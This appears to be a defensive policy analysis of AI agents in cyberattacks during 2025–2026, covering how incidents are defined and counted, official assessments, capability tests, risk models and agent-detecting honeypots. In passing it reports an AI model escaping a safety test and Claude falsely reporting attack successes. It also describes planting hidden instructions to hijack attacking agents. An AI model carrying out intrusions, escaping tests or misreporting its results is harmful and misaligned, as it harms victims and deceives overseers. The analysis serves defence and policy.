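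Google set a stricter standard for human involvement but required fewer stages of an attack. Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote the Google Threat Intelligence Group report, told Information Age that exploit_agent was the first example her team had identified of an attacker automating the work of finding a flaw, writing the attack code and using it to gain access. Otto quotes the report's condition that this happened "without a human in the loop". GTG-1002 does not meet that condition because people approved the move to a live attack. But Claude then spread through networks and sorted stolen data, which Google's definition does not require.

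On 8 September, Google said that it had not observed fully autonomous attack pipelines in the wild. Its report covered the second quarter, which ended the day before the attack on Taiwan began, so the statement does not contradict Dream's claim from four weeks earlier. On 30 October, the Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote of "highly-automated intrusions", and about two weeks later it announced full automation. Although the wording changed only slightly, the group was now reporting a first rather than an established trend.

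OpenAI's agents had completed the same three steps at Hugging Face in July, but Google's claim was about "threat actors", meaning people or groups who attack on purpose.

Two other firsts concern different things. In May, Google announced that it had for the first time found zero-day attack code that it believed an attacker had developed with AI, a claim about how the code was made. Tenable calls JADEPUFFER, an attacker not in the table, the "first documented agentic threat actor".

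The first autonomous cyberattack happened in September 2025, in July 2026 or later in 2026, depending on how many human approvals the definition allows, how many stages the AI has to complete and whether accidents count.

### What other lists include

JADEPUFFER got in through a flaw in Langflow, the program that knaithe's agent later attacked without success, and then extorted money over a database. Tenable cites an analysis by the security company Sysdig, which found that the agent worked out why a step had failed and issued a correction within 31 seconds, good evidence that it was responding to a result.

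JADEPUFFER is one of seven incidents that Tenable had linked by August 2026. The other six are the Taiwan campaign, knaithe, the escape of a leading AI model from a safety test, and three attacks from the first half of 2026. Tenable does not name or describe those three attacks, so readers cannot tell whether they are new or already appear elsewhere under other names.

Official lists have gaps too, so a government that relies on them can miss attacks. CERT-EU reviewed 385 public reports for its August brief and included knaithe's campaign, whose agent failed, but it left out the attack on Taiwan. An agent took thousands of records in that attack, which Dream had made public on 12 August and Taiwan's ministry had confirmed the next day.

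The brief also lists the August attacks on PaperCut's printing software, without mentioning AI. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that the firm GreyNoise tracked one campaign against PaperCut that began four days after the disclosure. The attackers probably used language models to build their attack code, and in one network they took over the domain administrator's account within minutes. CERT-EU published its brief on 3 September, a week after PaperCut's warning, so the role of AI may not have been known yet. An incident can stay in official records as an ordinary attack if nobody updates the entry.

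Riley describes two more cases that have too little documentation to include in the table. One attacker used the open-source framework CAIRN during an intrusion in the American aerospace sector. Another used a customised version of PentAGI to scan a wide range of organisations in Asia from late August to early October. Neither account shows how much the agents decided or whether the scans led to break-ins.

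Anthropic's files probably contain many more cases. Malpedia, a malware catalogue hosted by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, tags Anthropic's September report with 37 group labels, and the table includes three of them. Many of the others may refer to propaganda or fraud. The list is also incomplete, since it omits the Russian espionage group GTG-20006.

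## Assessing the risk when many attacks are hidden

Published lists of incidents leave out some attacks that are public and all those that remain hidden. Officials still have to judge how dangerous AI agents are. Some have access to secret intelligence, but part of what they publish relies on the same company reports and chance discoveries that everyone else uses.

### What officials have concluded

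The broadest assessment is the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. They found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed hackers use AI, but were unsure whether it had increased the overall number or severity of attacks. Their evidence came mainly from incident reports and threat intelligence, which they said "rarely allow for confident attribution", meaning attribution of a trend to AI rather than of an attack to a culprit. If recorded attempts to steal login details rise by 23%, the cause may be AI, better detection or something unrelated.

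They therefore judged each type of attack separately. They thought AI had very likely contributed to the growth in phishing and deepfakes. They thought its contribution to the theft of data and credentials was limited, and that other factors probably mattered more in the development of attack code.

*Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, by Britain's NCSC, looks ahead to 2028 and combines classified intelligence that outsiders cannot see with industry, academic and public sources. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that the agency, in its annual review published on 3 November 2026, called it "highly likely" that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028. In British intelligence assessments, "highly likely" means a probability of roughly 80–90%.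 But the forecast could come true without an autonomous cyberattack, because AI-powered malware is not always autonomous. The model in LAMEHUG, for example, only answered a fixed set of requests.

According to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is highly likely to make attackers faster and more efficient but unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the agency expects attackers to use AI more to scale up existing techniques than to find new flaws.

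The American intelligence agencies have said less in public. Their Annual Threat Assessment, released on 18 March 2026, names AI and quantum computing as critical emerging technologies (Wang, 2026, *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment*). The National Interest (2026) praised its analysis of cyber threats but complained that it hedged on specific ongoing operations. The agencies may have good reason to hedge, since describing an operation can reveal how they discovered it. The assessment also came out more than three months before AI agents attacked Taiwan's government and Hugging Face.

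The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published its main report in September 2026, but it covers incidents from 2025. ENISA (2026) found that criminals, state-linked hackers and propaganda groups were all continuing to adopt AI. Different kinds of attackers were also increasingly using similar tools, which made the attackers harder to tell apart. In November the agency rated the threat level for 2025 and 2026 "substantial", according to Kitson (2026), in *European cyber security watchdog*. Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026) reported ENISA's view that AI was also shortening the time attackers take to exploit vulnerabilities.

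Official statistics can undercount attacks that are meant to stay hidden. Ideologically motivated activity made up 57.3% of what ENISA recorded, and espionage by state-linked groups made up 5.9%. Much of the ideological activity consisted of hacktivists overloading public websites. Hacktivists want people to notice their attacks, while spies try to avoid detection, so espionage probably accounts for more than 5.9% of all activity.

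### Judgements that events overtook

The incidents of summer and autumn 2026 overtook some of these judgements within months.

| Judgement | Later evidence | How it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had reported an end-to-end attack by a general-purpose AI system (February) | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Google described exploit_agent in November | Overtaken |
| Agents could not reliably carry out long attacks (February) | Agents worked for about four days against both Taiwan's government and Hugging Face | Largely overtaken |
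| AI mainly speeds up or scales known methods (February, and the NCSC in November) | Most attackers used ordinary weaknesses, but OpenAI's agents found and exploited zero-days | Holds for most known attacks |
| AI's effect on the number of attacks is unknown (February) | Many more cases, but no count of all attacks | Still holds |

Bengio and colleagues also thought that malware relying on an AI model was easy to disrupt, because the company hosting the model could suspend the attacker's account. Embedding the model in the malware would prevent this, but they considered current models too large to embed. Running the model inside a hacked cloud system, as Google suspects UNC6508 of doing, also avoids suspension and doesn't require a smaller model.

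The NCSC's public position shifted within a month. On 3 November, Martin reported that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Later that month, the agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both statements can be true, because hackers who switch from working by hand to using AI increase the number of AI-assisted attacks without necessarily raising the total. The agency may also have received new evidence. In December, Peter Haigh wrote in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in the leading models had changed the risk calculus for every organisation.

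Yearly reports are bound to lag in this field. A report published in September on the previous year's incidents may describe attack tools that are well out of date.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose attackers run 200 campaigns with AI agents in a year. They use monitored services in 150 of them, and the companies that run those services detect and publish 20%. They self-host their models in the other 50, and only 2% of those become known. The public hears of 31 campaigns, 30 from the first group and one from the second.

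The next year, attackers still run 200 campaigns, but the split reverses.

| Scenario | Monitored campaigns, known | Self-hosted campaigns, known | Total known |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year, 200 campaigns | 30 of 150 | 1 of 50 | 31 |
| Split reversed, 200 campaigns | 10 of 50 | 3 of 150 | 13 |
| Split reversed, 400 campaigns | 20 of 100 | 6 of 300 | 26 |

The number of known campaigns falls by more than half, from 31 to 13, although the number of attacks has not changed. It would fall even if attacks doubled. These figures are averages, and chance would move the 31 by about five in a typical year, which is too little to explain the drop.

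Estimating the total number of campaigns from the public ones is just as difficult. An official who knows only that 31 campaigns became public could assume that this was 20% of the total and estimate 155, or assume that it was 2% and estimate 1,550. To choose between these estimates, the official needs to know how many attackers self-host, and that number is hidden.

Seeing no self-hosted campaigns would also prove little. Each has a 98% chance of staying hidden, so the chance that all 50 stay hidden is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Even with 148 campaigns, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none.

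This assumes that researchers discover each campaign independently of the others, but one exposed server can reveal many at once, as VULONE's revealed 66 operations. If ten operators each ran five of the 50 campaigns, and researchers found either all of an operator's campaigns or none, the chance of finding no campaigns would rise to about 82%.

All these percentages are invented. Nobody has published good estimates of the real ones, and they probably change as developers improve their monitoring and attackers get better at hiding.

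### Misreading the known cases

The worked example shows why an official should not assume that fewer reports mean fewer attacks. Reports may also rise without an increase in attacks, because developers have improved their detection or decided to publish more.

Inferring which models attackers prefer from companies' threat reports is also risky. If DeepSeek published such reports and Anthropic did not, the public record of the same attacks would look very different. Exposed workspaces are less biased evidence because their discovery does not depend on the model's developer, but the four in the comparison of cases are far too few to establish attackers' preferences.

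The workspaces that researchers find give a distorted picture of operators. Suppose that half of all operators are careful with their files and half are careless, and that researchers find 1% of the careful ones and 10% of the careless ones. About 91% of the known operators would then be careless. An official who judged attackers' skill from those cases would probably underestimate the rest, although an operator can be careless with files and still be a capable hacker, as the owner of exploit_agent showed.

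Several reports of an attack can all rely on the same source. CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025* describes a "reportedly China-linked" attacker who directed a jailbroken AI agent against 30 entities and broke into a few of them. This description closely matches the GTG-1002 campaign and, like MITRE's entry on that campaign, is probably based on Anthropic's report, so it should not count as separate confirmation.

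### What officials can know without the logs

Hidden attacks arguably matter less than these examples suggest, because people notice when an attack stops a factory or cuts off electricity, even if no company has logs of it. AsiaOne mentions a 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover that caused more than $260 million in direct losses, and recent attacks on refrigeration in French supermarkets. The NCSC puts the annual cost of malicious cyber activity to British organisations at almost $20 billion. If self-hosted agents were causing many disasters, totals like that should rise sharply.

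This argument works well for sabotage and ransomware, where the attacker breaks something or demands money. It works less well for espionage, because a victim may never learn that somebody copied its files, and it misses attackers who gain access and wait. Damage figures also do not show how much AI contributed, and they arrive too late to serve as a warning.

A second argument is that the known cases set a minimum. One confirmed break-in by an agent proves that agents can break in, however many cases remain undiscovered. But the minimum is only as reliable as the cases behind it. Claude falsely reported some successes in the GTG-1002 campaign, and an official who counted an agent's claims as break-ins would set the minimum too high.

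Some decisions don't require an estimate of the hidden attacks. The NCSC recommends keeping devices up to date, limiting administrator access and backing up important files, which helps against attacks by both people and agents. Jonathon Ellison, the agency's director for national resilience, said in August that known weaknesses were a more immediate problem for many organisations than AI finding new ones, according to Nextgov's *AI advances are pushing governments to treat cyberattacks as routine*. Canada is planning which basic services the government should preserve in an extreme disruption, such as three months without the internet, and that work is useful whatever the cause.

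Other decisions, such as whether to tighten monitoring, depend on what share of attacks is hidden. If nearly all serious attackers use monitored services, stricter monitoring could stop many of them. If most host their own models, it would mainly inconvenience legitimate users, and the money might be better spent on defending likely victims. A government cannot determine from the known cases which of these is the case.

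### Capability tests

Testers can download an open-weight model and measure what it does, as CAISI has done with Chinese models, without relying on an attacker to cooperate or make mistakes. But it is hard to infer from a test score how the model would perform in a real attack.

Bengio and colleagues give several reasons why test scores can mislead. Many tests let the model read a program's source code, which attackers often cannot see, and most test separate skills instead of a complete attack. One AI system finished in the top 3% of a high-school-level competition but solved nothing in a professional one. Models have improved greatly since then, but good results on one kind of task can still be a poor predictor of results on another.

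A model's test score may overstate what it can do because its developer accidentally trained it on the test questions, or understate it because the testers gave the model poor tools or failed to bring out its full ability. Outside researchers have reportedly gotten better results from some models than pre-release tests did. An agent may also get stuck at a point where a human operator could easily help, so testing it alone can underestimate what the two could do together.

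Tests on real networks would narrow the gap. Britain has begun running leading AI systems on its government's networks in Project DROMOS. It planned a four-week pilot, then extended the work to live systems, where the AI found "hundreds of potential security issues, including critical vulnerabilities", according to Martin. However, the testers had permission, and the finding counts potential issues rather than successful break-ins.

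*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* recommends tests that pit AI attackers against AI defenders, and tests of how well a model stays hidden. The stealth tests could be especially useful because if defenders on a realistic network noticed one attack in five, officials would have some basis for estimating a detection rate, whereas the rates used above are invented. They would still have to allow for victims who notice an attack and tell nobody.

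### Risk models

A simple quantitative risk model multiplies the number of operators by the attacks each makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the average damage from a success. For example, if a hypothetical 100 operators each made ten attacks a year, with a 5% success rate and average damage of $200,000 per success, the expected loss would be $10 million a year.

The result is very sensitive to errors in the four figures. If each could be three times too high or too low, the true loss could be anywhere from about $120,000 to $810 million. The errors would probably not all be in the same direction. If they are independent, they partly cancel, and a more typical range is about $1.1 million to $90 million, which is still very wide for a budget.

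Capability tests help estimate the success rate, and insurers and victims know something about damage. Public evidence is weakest on the number of operators and attacks, because estimating those depends on visibility. Average damage is also misleading because a few disasters can make up most of the total. The direct losses from the Jaguar Land Rover attack alone were 26 times the $10 million in this example.

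A model like this is more useful for comparing policies than for predicting losses. If a policy halves the success rate, it halves the expected loss whether the starting figure was $1 million or $100 million. Officials can also use the model to decide which unknown figure to spend money on measuring.

### Honeypots

A honeypot is a decoy system that looks vulnerable and records attacks on it. Unlike provider logs, it works equally well whether the attacker's model runs on an American company's servers or on a laptop in China. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* suggests that honeypots designed for AI agents could become a lasting source of data on how common agent attacks are and what the attackers want.

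The main problem is telling agents apart from the ordinary programs that constantly scan the internet. Reworr and Volkov of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, tried to solve it in *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) by hiding instructions in the text that a common type of decoy server sent to visitors. A simple scanning program ignores such instructions. A person might follow them but needs time to read and type, so a quick and sensible response suggests a language model.

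In about three months, one decoy system recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and eight potential AI agents. A single agent can make many attempts, so these numbers do not show what share of the attempts came from agents. The trial also took place well before GTG-1002, so its count does not show how common agents are in late 2026. The method is still useful because a government could use it to track changes from month to month.

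Planted instructions may become less effective because they are a harmless form of agent hijacking, which some newer models, such as Zhipu's GLM-5.2, resist well. An agent running on such a model might ignore the instructions and look like an ordinary scanner. The number of agents detected could then fall because models had become harder to hijack, even if no fewer agents were attacking.

Decoys might also reveal hidden attacks by recording how agents behave. knaithe's agent looked up n8n systems in China, found 25,209 and probed roughly 90. If defenders had added 250 decoys to that list and the agent had chosen its targets at random, it would have had about a 59% chance of probing at least one. A decoy with the open web form that the agent kept failing to find might have recorded the attack in full.

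Decoys on the open internet are much less likely to catch an operator who has already chosen a victim, such as Thailand's finance ministry. To catch that operator, the ministry would need decoys inside its own network. Even then, a decoy mostly shows what an agent did and when, and rarely who sent it.

British agencies may soon have another source of information about attacks. Martin reports that the government has allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents that will run inside organisations. If those organisations agree to share what the agents detect, the NCSC could compare attacks on many victims without relying on any AI developer's logs.

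### Who may gain access next

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) groups attackers into states, criminals, terrorists, hacktivists, thrill seekers and insiders. Known users of attack agents include a suspected state group, several criminal groups and an activist. Mid-sized criminal groups and states with small hacking programmes may benefit next, since both could use skilled labour they can't easily hire. An agent could give them techniques that once required an elite intelligence unit.

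Agents could change the threat from hacktivists most. Hacktivists have usually had little money or skill, which is one reason they overload or deface websites instead of breaking into networks. Agents could remove that limit, as the French-speaking activist's break-ins suggest. Terrorists have also lacked technical ability. Insiders already have access but may not know how to misuse it, and an agent could supply that knowledge.

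The NCSC forecast much of this in 2025. It considered it highly likely that the spread of AI tools would enable an "expanded range of state and non-state actors" to break into systems, but how fast this would happen was an open question. In July 2026, ENISA expected that open-weight models might match the leading models within nine to 12 months, or between April and July 2027, according to CISO Community's *Cybersecurity in the frontier AI era* (2026), which summarised ENISA's recommendations. By December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro had done about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one simulated network, so ENISA's estimate looks too slow for at least some kinds of attack.

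Agents that could work for weeks or months against well-defended networks would be a larger change. METR has estimated that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months, and Britain's AISI has estimated about eight months for cybersecurity tasks. Going from tasks that take a person one working day to tasks that take a month requires a little over four doublings, or two and a half to three years at those rates. If progress continues at the same pace and test tasks resemble real campaigns, such agents could arrive between 2028 and 2030, but either assumption could be wrong.

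Operators would have a reason to give such agents more independence, because someone who rents servers, buys access and repairs broken connections by hand leaves traces that investigators can follow. An agent that does this work itself could leave fewer clues to its operator's identity. It would also be harder to stop if the operator lost control of it, and investigators might then trace an attack to a person who no longer knew what the agent was doing.
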